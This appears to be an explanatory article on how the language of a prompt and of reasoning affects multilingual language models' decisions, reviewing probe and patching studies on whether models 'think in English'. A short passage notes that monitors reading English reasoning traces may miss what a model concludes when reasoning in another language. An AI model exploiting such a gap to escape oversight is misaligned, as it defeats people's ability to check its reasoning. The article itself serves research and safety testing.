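# Does the language a model answers in change how it decides?

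## Where language enters a model's decision

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, and the well-known ones work in dozens of languages. Safety tests often rest on the assumption that a model which handles a question well in English will also handle its translation well. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. A young man from a wealthy family has been dating a woman for six months. She is a recovering addict and she is pregnant, and his parents refuse to help her financially unless she first takes a paternity test. A model given this story in English condemns the parents' ultimatum, but the same model supports the parents when given a standard Chinese translation.

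The facts of the dispute are the same in English and Chinese. The Chinese wording may change how the model interprets the story, or the model may interpret it the same way but weigh it differently when reasoning in Chinese. Li and colleagues separated these two explanations by mixing the languages. Here the verdict followed the language of the reasoning, since an English story with Chinese reasoning led to the same verdict as when both were in Chinese. The English reasoning emphasized equality, because the parents were using their money as leverage over someone weaker. The Chinese reasoning put loyalty first and treated the test as a way to protect the family line.

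One dispute cannot show how common such reversals are. Understanding how they can happen requires a rough picture of how a model turns a question into an answer.

### From a question to an answer

Software first splits a text into tokens, short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word, a punctuation mark or a Chinese character. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts every list, partly by using information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. In early layers, the hidden state for "bank" holds little beyond the word itself, but in later layers it can reflect that the text concerns a river. After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state at the end of the text into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The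 software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for each token of the reply.

This procedure doesn't restrict the model to one language. French and Chinese tokens share one vocabulary and pass through the same layers, and at each step the model could in principle continue in either language.

A model gets its abilities in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have it predict the next token in a huge number of documents and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI developer Anthropic, explains why this simple task teaches a model so much. A model has to learn long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and it has to keep track of what each character wants and knows to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job.

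Most of the training documents are in English. Developers rarely publish the proportion of each language, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from the mix of languages in the models' output. They had each model write 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens without a prompt and ran a language identifier over the results. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

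| Estimated share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Russian | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Even for Qwen, a Chinese model, the estimated training data is nearly three quarters English. Russian, the second most common language in the web sample, is almost absent from the estimates for all three models. To check the method, Takase and Honda applied it to two sizes of the older Llama 2, whose developers published figures, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. A rank correlation measures how well the estimated order of the languages matches the published order, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The method also requires a model that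 has had no further training after pretraining, which rules out most closed commercial systems.

Models tend to be less capable in languages with little available text. On school mathematics problems translated from English, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 78.8% in English and 54.8% in Swahili. A larger Gemma 3 model had a smaller drop, from 96.0% to 84.4%. A wrong answer to one of these problems is an error, but the paternity dispute has no agreed correct answer, so a model that sides with the parents when answering in Chinese may have fully understood the question.

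The second stage is post-training. After pretraining, a model will continue any document in any voice. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing replies they consider helpful and accurate and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues think of the result as a character, "the Assistant", whose traits and preferences the model has learned to write, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, post-training might produce a single character who speaks many languages, or different characters for users writing in Chinese and in English.

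Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates its use with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a trace answers "a sugar cube" and then gives a strained explanation for each line, such as that white sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model goes through the lines and considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "a coffee bean".

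The trace can help because each token the model writes becomes input for every later round, so an early sentence about the parents' wealth can influence the rest of the argument. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) sets out a common format in which a pair of markers encloses the trace and the final answer follows the closing marker. However, the trace is output rather than a record of the hidden states, and a model may already lean towards an answer that the trace has yet to reach.

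### Four places where language can act

Language can therefore affect a model's decision at four points: the prompt, the internal states, the reasoning trace and the final answer.

The prompt language is the easiest to change, but also the hardest to change without affecting anything else. A translation replaces nearly every token and may shift the tone or connotations of the story. It also gives a clue about who is asking, since a question in Czech probably comes from a Czech speaker. A model trained to predict text from context can use that clue.

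A model's internal states are lists of numbers, so they have no visible language. Researchers can apply a probe, a tool that translates an internal state into something readable, and report which language the result most resembles. This latent language is always an estimate and depends partly on the probe.

The reasoning language is the language of the trace, and experimenters usually set it by instruction. Li and colleagues told each of thirteen models that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks exclusively in that language. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese whatever the instruction. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports the same difficulty and works around it by writing the first words of the trace in the desired language and letting the model continue.

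The answer language comes last, and it normally matches the user's but need not. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. It had learned the reply language as a fact about a character, without any cue from the language of the question. In many tests, though, the answer is a bare letter or number and hardly has a language.

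Many studies change the language in several of these places at once. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the question and the instructions on how to reason and format the answer all switch to the target language together. This is a sensible way to imitate a user who works entirely in one language, but you can't tell from it which of the switches mattered. According to Li and colleagues, most comparisons of models across languages either use the same language throughout or vary only the prompt language. Their experiment adds mismatched conditions, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) does the same for English and Japanese.

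Mismatched conditions still don't fully isolate the effect of reasoning language. The instruction that Li and colleagues used covers both the model's reasoning and its output, so the short explanation with each verdict changes language along with the trace. (The verdict itself is a Y or an N in every condition.) They also stress that the instruction controls the text a model writes, not the computation behind it. The effect of reasoning language they report is therefore the effect of asking for reasoning in that language, including anything else the request changes, which may be more than vocabulary when a model plays a native Chinese speaker.

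### Polyglots and multitudes

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, distinguish two ways a multilingual model might behave. A polyglot expresses the same views in every language. A multitude behaves like a set of monolingual models, each with its own values, and the language of the question determines which one answers. In their illustration, a model responds to two survey-style statements in English and German. It agrees in both languages that protecting the environment is important, as a polyglot would. It agrees in English that work is a duty towards society but disagrees in German, as a multitude might.

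The "theoretical" polyglot that Li and colleagues describe is a standard of comparison rather than a description of how people behave, since human polyglots are not perfectly consistent either. Li and colleagues point to psychology experiments in which bilingual people made more utilitarian choices, giving more weight to the total outcome, when they faced a moral dilemma in a foreign language.

Labat and colleagues define the two hypotheses by a model's answers. A polyglot's answers match across languages, apart from noise, while a multitude's differ between languages but are stable within each one. For example, a multitude's German answer and its conflicting English answer both stay the same when someone reorders the options or labels them with numbers instead of letters. Stability matters because a model that picks options partly at random will also give different answers across languages,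 and those differences don't reflect any views. When Labat and colleagues gave models survey questions in eight European languages, neither hypothesis held throughout, and the outcome depended on the question.

The simplest polyglot would form its opinions in a shared concept space, a part of the hidden states where the same meaning looks similar in every language. The early layers would map a German or English sentence into that space, and the late layers would turn the result back into words. If researchers altered an opinion inside the space, answers should change in every language. The simplest multitude would keep its opinions in language-specific parts of the network, so changing the German opinion would leave the English one unchanged.

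Some evidence favours a shared space of this kind. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports on a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its internal patterns were most widely shared between languages in the middle layers and less so in the early and late layers, just as in models trained mainly on English. The studies of factual knowledge that Labat and colleagues review disagree. Some find that models represent a fact abstractly and later layers put it into words. Others find that the sharing is shallow, or that models memorise facts separately for each language.

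The link between a model's internal representations and its answers is looser than the two pictures suggest. A model could represent "work is a duty towards society" identically in English and German and still answer differently, if its hidden states also record which language is in use and later layers act on that record. The shared opinion could also be distorted when the model puts it into words. Conversely, a model with separate stores for each language could hold the same opinion in both because its English and German training texts happened to agree, so matching answers do not establish a shared space. Labat and colleagues looked only at the answers and left the question of internal representation to future work.

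In their experiment the models wrote no reasoning. The researchers took the most probable option after a single pass through the layers, so only the language of the prompt could select a member of the multitude. When a model reasons in writing, the trace can also do the selecting, and in the paternity case the trace did so rather than the prompt.

### What tests in English can miss

Whether a model decides the same way in every language matters for safety. Developers test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, gives sound advice and treats people fairly, and they do much of this in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. Safety research also favors English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications by Yong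 and colleagues, which found a persistent and growing gap between languages. Yet Li and colleagues note that most users of language models are not English speakers. English tests would serve these users well enough if models decided the same way in every language, but if decisions change with the language, the tests don't show how models behave for many of them.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) put 6,000 prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics to ten models in twelve South Asian languages, which more than 1.2 billion people speak. The safety judgment agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases. That figure is low partly because twelve languages offer many chances to disagree. If each version of a prompt independently received the usual judgment 84% of the time, all twelve would match for only about one prompt in eight. Still, 84% is poor for a safeguard,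 and testing only in English could not have revealed the problem.

The same doubt applies to monitors, the people or programs that read a model's reasoning or internal states to catch unwanted behaviour. If the reasoning language can change the model's decision, English traces may be a poor guide to what it concludes when it reasons in Chinese, even for a reviewer who has read a thousand of them.

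The number of pairings of prompt language and reasoning language to test grows quickly, from four with two languages to 144 with twelve. Li and colleagues estimate that 3*n* − 2 pairings are enough for *n* languages. Twelve languages would then need 34, whereas many safety claims rest on a single run in English.

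## Do models think in English? What the probes show

Researchers can only estimate the language of a model's hidden states. Under the popular English-pivot hypothesis, a model translates a question into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back just before responding. This is plausible because most training text is English and because having a model translate the question into English first can often improve its answers.

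If a model weighed the paternity dispute in English regardless of the language of the prompt and the trace, the Chinese and English versions should normally end in the same verdict. Any difference would have to come from translating into or out of English.

### Reading a hidden state as words

Researchers usually test the hypothesis with the logit lens, which dates from 2020. A model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This is possible because hidden states have the same length at every layer.

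The output step relies on a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the software multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that token's row and adds up the products. The score, or logit, is high when the row and the hidden state point in a similar direction. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With *W* for the unembedding matrix and *h* for the hidden state (rescaled to the size that the output step expects), the whole calculation is:

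*p* = softmax(*Wh*)

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Meta's Llama-2 models. The prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" with its translation left blank. The correct answer is "花" (flower), which the model ranks first after the last layer. But in the middle layers, the logit lens gives the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

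### The detour through English

Wendler and colleagues ran such tests on all three sizes of Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word, or fill the gap in a sentence such as "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". For the Chinese tests, the researchers picked 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly from the lens.

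In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply around the middle, while Chinese grew slowly, overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. English also came first when the models only had to repeat a German, French or Russian word, which requires no translation. When they repeated a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary explains this. All their Chinese words had their own token, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seems shorter for words that do. Some of the English that the lens detects may therefore reflect which words have their own token.

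The researchers also examined the largest model's hidden states without converting them into words. They measured how closely a state lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, on a scale where a typical row scores 100%. The states scored about 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% just as Chinese replaced English. So through most of the layers, much of each hidden state lay in directions that have no effect on the token scores. The logit lens can't detect anything stored in those directions, such as which language the answer should be in.

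A toy calculation shows how this can produce English readings. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The first represents the concept of a flower, the second represents language (positive for Chinese and negative for English), and the third indicates how strongly the answer should be in Chinese. Let the row for "flower" be (2, −1, 0) and the row for "花" be (1, 1, 0). A middle-layer state of (2, 0, 5) is neutral between the languages in its second number but strongly indicates a Chinese answer in its third. "Flower" scores 4 and "花" scores 2, so softmax gives the English word 88%. The English word scores higher only because its row has a larger first number, and the third number has no effect because both rows have a zero there. If later layers use the third number to change the state to (2, 3, 0), the scores become 1 and 5, and "花" gets 98%.

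Wendler and colleagues prefer a similar explanation. They think the middle layers work with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to others because the model saw so much English in training. If so, the model's internal common language consists of concepts biased towards English, and the model does not translate into English. Later accounts often drop this distinction. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, cites the paper as confirmation that models like Llama-2 implicitly reason in English-based states, and describes an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon.

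### What happens with other training data

If the lean comes from the training data, a different mix of languages should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models of the same size: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training mainly in Japanese; and LLM-jp, which was trained from scratch on equal parts English and Japanese. The researchers used 166 words and the same three tasks. Because many words took several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities to get one probability per word.

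| Model | Training text | Middle layers when answering in Japanese | In French | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Both, mostly English | Both, mostly English |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Mostly Japanese | More English | More Japanese |

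So the pivot isn't always English. LLM-jp also leaned towards whichever of its two main languages was closer to the language of the answer: Japanese for Chinese, which shares many of its characters, and English for French, which shares much of its vocabulary. Swallow didn't follow this pattern in translation. Its middle layers showed more Japanese when it translated into French than into Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues could not establish why.

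They also looked for signs that the latent language affects the content of answers as well as their wording. For example, they asked in Japanese in which month the school year starts in Japan (April). On such questions, where the right answer depends on the country, the middle layers favoured answers that fitted the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards answers that fitted the culture of the question. This is the finding closest to a change of judgment, but it comes from a small set of questions, and the later layers corrected the lean before the model answered.

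In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) studied Aya-23, a Cohere model that covers 23 languages in a more even mix. They compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.1, whose training text is about 8% non-English, and with a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. The models translated words between pairs of 13 languages, in 54 combinations. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, the lens showed several languages at once in layers 20 to 27 of 32, including Japanese, which had no part in the task. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the final layers. In the Chinese-adapted model, Chinese dominated in most layers, even though the source word was English.

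English was still the strongest language in Aya-23's middle layers. Some English is expected in that example because English was the source language, but English activation was also significantly higher in the wider comparison. A balanced training mix seems to weaken the lean toward English without removing it. Across all three models, the language of the answer affected the readings more than the language of the question. Changing the answer language significantly changed the readings for 12 of the 13 languages the lens tracked, while changing the question language did so for 7.

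### Whole sentences and steering

Single-word tasks don't show what happens when a model writes freely. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four larger models write 720 sentences each and checked the layers behind every word for its English equivalent. In one French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in Llama 3.1's layers before it produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" had no such English stage. In a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own food, "growing" appeared in the hidden states several tokens before the model wrote the verb "kweken".

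Nouns and verbs often had an English stage across the four models, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23. For sentences in Mandarin, the share of words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because its characters can't be mistaken for English words, whereas the lens can't distinguish the Dutch word "water" from the English one. The share was generally lower in more multilingual models, although Schut and colleagues think model size may also matter.

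The logit lens only reads the hidden states, so these counts don't show whether later layers use the English reading. Schut and colleagues therefore also steered the model by altering those states. A steering vector for love, for example, is the hidden state for "love" minus the hidden state for "hate". Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states while the model writes should make love a more likely topic. They built such vectors for 72 target words in five languages, and used a second vector to set the output language. A trial succeeded if the sentence was coherent and contained the target word.

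Vectors built from English text generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. For example, a vector from English sentences steered a French sentence towards animals more easily than a vector from French sentences did. Schut and colleagues argue that all the vectors would work about equally well if the concept space were truly universal. They conclude that models make their key choices of meaning in a space close to English, which they present as a challenge to Wendler and colleagues.

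The steering result is stronger evidence than any reading of the states, because the researchers changed the states and the output changed too. But the result could also arise because a model has seen far more English, so its English states give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all languages share. The vectors for one concept were fairly similar across languages, which fits this explanation, although they also had a part specific to each language. Schut and colleagues suggest that the two camps may be studying different things, since a model can encode a concept in a form that it doesn't use when writing. The two camps also use different tasks, since a single-word test has one correct continuation while an open sentence has many.

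### When the probes disagree

Nearly all of these results depend on the logit lens, which had known weaknesses before anyone used it to look for English. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that layers can represent the same thing in different ways, which they call representational drift, while the output step fits only the last layer. In BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the lens's top reading in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last received.

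Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased toward some tokens whatever the text. They averaged its readings over many texts and compared them with the averaged final output. At most layers of the model GPT-Neo, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, on a scale where zero means identical distributions. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A lens this strongly biased could easily be biased toward English tokens, though Belrose and colleagues were not studying languages.

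Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer before the output step:

*p* = softmax(*W*(*Ah* + *b*))

Here *A* is a matrix that converts the hidden state into the form the last layer uses, and *b* is a fixed shift. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained *A* and *b* so that the reading at each layer came as close as possible to the model's final output. This removed most of the bias. However, Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because this training would hide the effect they were looking for. If a "flower" state in the middle layers reliably leads to "花" at the end, training makes the tuned lens decode that state as "花".

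*Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) uses a geometric probe that doesn't rely on the model's vocabulary. The probe takes the hidden states that a model produces at one layer while reading the same 100 sentences in nine languages. It reduces them to the directions along which they vary most, keeping 98% of the variation, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's states. Together, these distributions form a Gaussian mixture model, which gives the probability that any hidden state belongs to each language's distribution. If a model routed everything through English, the probe should assign its hidden states for French and Hindi sentences to the English distribution.

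In the two small multilingual models Shani and Basirat tested, mGPT and BLOOM, the clouds overlapped in the middle layers, but no language absorbed the rest. English, like most of the others, scored around 0.1, which they take to mean that it dominates about 10% of the tokens of other languages. But with nine clouds, a probe that couldn't tell the languages apart would give each of them 0.11. The scores are therefore good evidence against an English pivot in these two models, but weak evidence of how much influence any one language has. The choice of models also matters, because English made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text.

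Until 2026, the logit lens had mostly found English in English-heavy models, and the geometric probe had found no dominant language in more balanced ones. The difference could have come from the models or the probes. To separate these explanations, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied all three probes to the same hidden states, covering up to 27 languages and up to twelve models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

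They first repeated the word tests with the raw logit lens and found the familiar pattern. Llama-2 gave English words a high probability when translating between two other languages. Aya-23 gave them a lower probability, and Apertus, a newer and more multilingual model, gave them the lowest. They then tested exam-style questions in ten non-English languages. Because there was no fixed list of answers to score, they used the two lenses to generate short continuations from the middle of each question and ran a language identifier on the results, a step the geometric probe didn't need.

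The raw logit lens assigned even more probability to English than it had in the word tests. The tuned lens, applied to the same states, shifted towards the language of the question. The geometric probe also gave much more probability to the question's language and less to English, particularly in the third quarter of the layers. Used alone, the raw logit lens would suggest that these models work in English, while either of the other two probes would suggest that they mostly don't.

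The gap between the raw lens and the geometric probe depended on how multilingual the model was, which Bayazit and colleagues judged by its accuracy on questions in 44 languages. The gap was widest in models they class as moderately multilingual, such as Llama 3.1, where the lens still showed a lot of English while the geometric probe already pointed more to the question's language. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, both probes showed little English in the late layers. Even there, the geometric probe sometimes pointed to a third language instead of the question's.

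Accuracy alone doesn't predict the gap. Llama 3.1 scored 48.9% and Apertus 53.1%, but their readings differed considerably. OLMo-2, a mainly English model, kept its languages in separate clouds through almost all its layers, with no mixed stage in the middle. These clouds were already distinct in the earliest saved copy tested from its training, while the lens readings took the first 20% to 30% of training to settle. In Apertus, the readings from both probes changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of the way through training. The two probes seldom agreed on the leading language at any point in either model's training. The subject of the questions and later training on instructions made much less difference.

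Both alternatives can be biased towards the language of the question, just as the raw lens can be biased towards English. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, which in the middle of a Turkish question is Turkish. The geometric probe learns its clouds from states labelled with the language of the input, so it is best at recognising the input language, and it may respond to the script as much as to the language. Bayazit and colleagues accept that they can't say which probe is right, because there is no known true latent language to check against.

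Another problem is that the geometric probe's compression step can discard the information that identifies a language. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models from five families. In many of them, including all the Qwen3 models, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation in the layers where languages seemed most mixed. A simple classifier trained to recognise which of ten languages a hidden state came from did no better than chance when it used only the directions that the compression keeps, but was right 96% to 99% of the time when it used the discarded directions.

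In such layers the clouds overlap because the compression has removed the information that separates them. Bayazit and colleagues use the same 98% rule, though on models that Holmström and colleagues did not test, so some of the mixing Bayazit and colleagues report in early and middle layers could be an artefact of the compression. Their finding that the geometric probe favours the question's language is harder to explain this way, since losing information about language should make the clouds overlap more, not help the probe pick the right one.

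Holmström and colleagues recommend a measure that uses each token's full hidden state instead of compressing it. It finds the token's five nearest neighbours and records how often they come from other languages. Models with more mixing by this measure also did better in other languages after training on English examples, with a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.52 for the geometric measure. The neighbour measure shows how far languages share a space, but not whether that space is English or any other particular language.

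### What "thinks in English" can mean

The evidence supports some versions of the claim that models think in English. If one stops Llama-2 halfway through its layers while it translates from French to Chinese and applies its output step, the most probable word is often English. Studies of several English-heavy models found the same. Concepts in such models also seem to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The steering experiments suggest that directions taken from English have a particularly strong effect on what a model writes.

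None of this shows that the model translates the question into English and reasons about the translation. The English readings in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23 are mostly nouns and verbs, with few of the small words needed to form sentences. More importantly, the model never receives the word that the lens produces. If a researcher reads "flower" from layer 20, layer 21 still receives only the original list of numbers, including the parts that the lens ignores, whereas a "flower" that the model writes in a reasoning trace becomes input for everything that follows. As in the toy calculation, a state can be readable as English while the computation depends on a concept and a note about the target language. A shared middle stage doesn't require English either, since the small model in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* developed one without any English training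 text.

If the latent language were the medium of a model's reasoning, disturbing it should make the answers worse. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this by padding questions with long passages in English, Japanese or Chinese, and using the logit lens to measure how steadily each model kept to one latent language. The results were mixed. On some questions about geography and culture, the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 was less accurate when its latent language was less steady, as expected. But on English questions with English padding, Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 29% to 12% as the padding grew, even though its latent language remained English and about equally steady. This is a rough test, because long padding can lower accuracy for many reasons, but it gives little support to the idea that good answers depend on a steady latent language.

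A better test would remove whatever makes a state readable as English, leave the concept intact, and see whether the answer changes. Bayazit and colleagues did not try this. Schut and colleagues added directions to the hidden states, which shows that English-derived directions can influence a model but not that the model needs them without the intervention.

For moral questions, we also can't infer much about whose values a model will apply from a lean towards English in its middle layers. A state that the lens decodes as "family" could lead to an argument about equality or one about loyalty. In the paternity dispute, the English and Chinese verdicts differed despite any English lean inside the models.

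## How one shared meaning becomes an answer in one language

According to a common account of multilingual models, the early layers assemble tokens into words of a particular language, the middle layers work with concepts that many languages share, and the late layers turn the result into words of the answer language.

*LinguaMap* shows the pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B. The researchers gave the model the same exam questions in English and five other languages. At each layer, they measured how similar the directions of the hidden states were across languages, with 1 meaning identical. From layer 6 to layer 55 of 64, English scored about 0.99 against French and Spanish and just under 0.9 against Hindi. After layer 55, the scores fell slightly, and the logit lens began to show more words in the language of the question.

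The scores may be high partly because all the prompts had the format of exam questions. They also don't show that the model uses what the states have in common. To test that, researchers have to change a hidden state and see what happens to the answer.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with a technique called activation patching. They ran the smallest Llama-2 model on two prompts, copied a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and let the second run continue. The first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book". The second asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The copied state belonged to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The most likely answer to the second prompt then depended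 on the layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) |

At layer 14, for example, the copied state already specifies an Italian answer but doesn't yet specify a book. The model therefore selects the answer language before the concept, and researchers can change the language without changing the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual questions that found the reverse.

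The table doesn't show that the concept itself is shared. The model could store a German "book" and a French "book" separately and learn how to translate between each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts in several languages. Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*. The average over *n* prompts is then:

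*c* + (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₙ) / *n*

Averaging a concept's representations across languages keeps the concept intact but blurs the language-specific parts together. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would mix those versions into something the model couldn't use.

In the French-to-Chinese prompt, the researchers replaced the states at the word for "lemon" with the averaged states for "book", from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered "书", the Chinese for "book". When they started later, the model still translated "lemon", presumably because it had already read the word from that position. The averaged states produced better translations than ordinary ones, and the findings carried over to six other models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*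 (2026) also reports that such transfers work in a bilingual English-Japanese model only when they start at an early layer.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used the method in *When Meanings Meet* to find out when the shared space appears during training. They tested 26 copies of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, saved at different points. In one example, they averaged states for "mill" from Spanish-to-English and Polish-to-Russian prompts. They inserted the average into a prompt asking for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". A model with a shared concept of a mill should answer "moulin".

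For most language pairs, the transfer worked about as well as asking for the translation directly, or better, from early in training onwards. If models began with separate concepts for each language and merged them gradually, these transfers should have failed in the early copies. The gain over asking directly was largest for answers in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, which matches their order in the training data. Translation involving languages such as Estonian and Finnish improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers introduced texts translated between many languages instead of mainly to and from English. The developers also increased the share of high-quality text then, so the translated texts may not be the only cause of the improvement.

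Native speakers checked the answers and found that some of the apparent gains didn't come from better translation. The French "avocat", for example, means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model wrote "avocado" when it translated the word normally and "attorney" when it received the averaged states, and "attorney" happened to be the word in the answer key. Averaging keeps the sense the languages share and removes meanings that exist in only one of them. It would probably remove a word's moral connotations in the same way. A successful transfer shows that languages share a core meaning, but they may not share everything else a word contributes to a judgment.

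### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

In 2025, Anthropic looked for shared concepts in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a task that didn't involve translation. The model had to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used an interpretability tool to split the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to signal one thing, and traced which features influenced others as the model produced its answer.

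In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select a word in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the process, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three.

The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The first two swaps are strong tests of sharing because features taken from English had the expected effect in French and Chinese.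 However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt before the answer changed. That swap is therefore better evidence of what these features can do than of how much they do in a normal run.

English still had a special role. The shared features for largeness tended to push the model directly towards the English word, while the French and Chinese words depended more on extra features for saying a particular thing in a particular language. A model can therefore represent a meaning in a form common to all three languages and still default to English. This would explain why the logit lens often shows English in the middle layers.

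The researchers compared the features active in whole paragraphs and their translations to check that the pattern wasn't limited to opposites. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was particularly large between languages with different scripts.

### Scoring how multilingual a feature is

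Anthropic doesn't publish the mix of languages in its training data, so its study can't show how much the pattern depends on that mix. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes models that the researchers trained themselves. Four of these had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They were trained on web text that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model was trained without any English.

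The researchers analysed each model with a cross-layer transcoder, a tool similar to Anthropic's. It approximates part of each layer's computation with a small number of active features, chosen from about 25,000 per layer, and lets each feature contribute to later layers as well. They then counted how many short text sequences in each language activated a given feature. If *A*ₗ is the count for language *l*, that language's share is:

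*p*ₗ = *A*ₗ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

The score is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*₅ log *p*₅)

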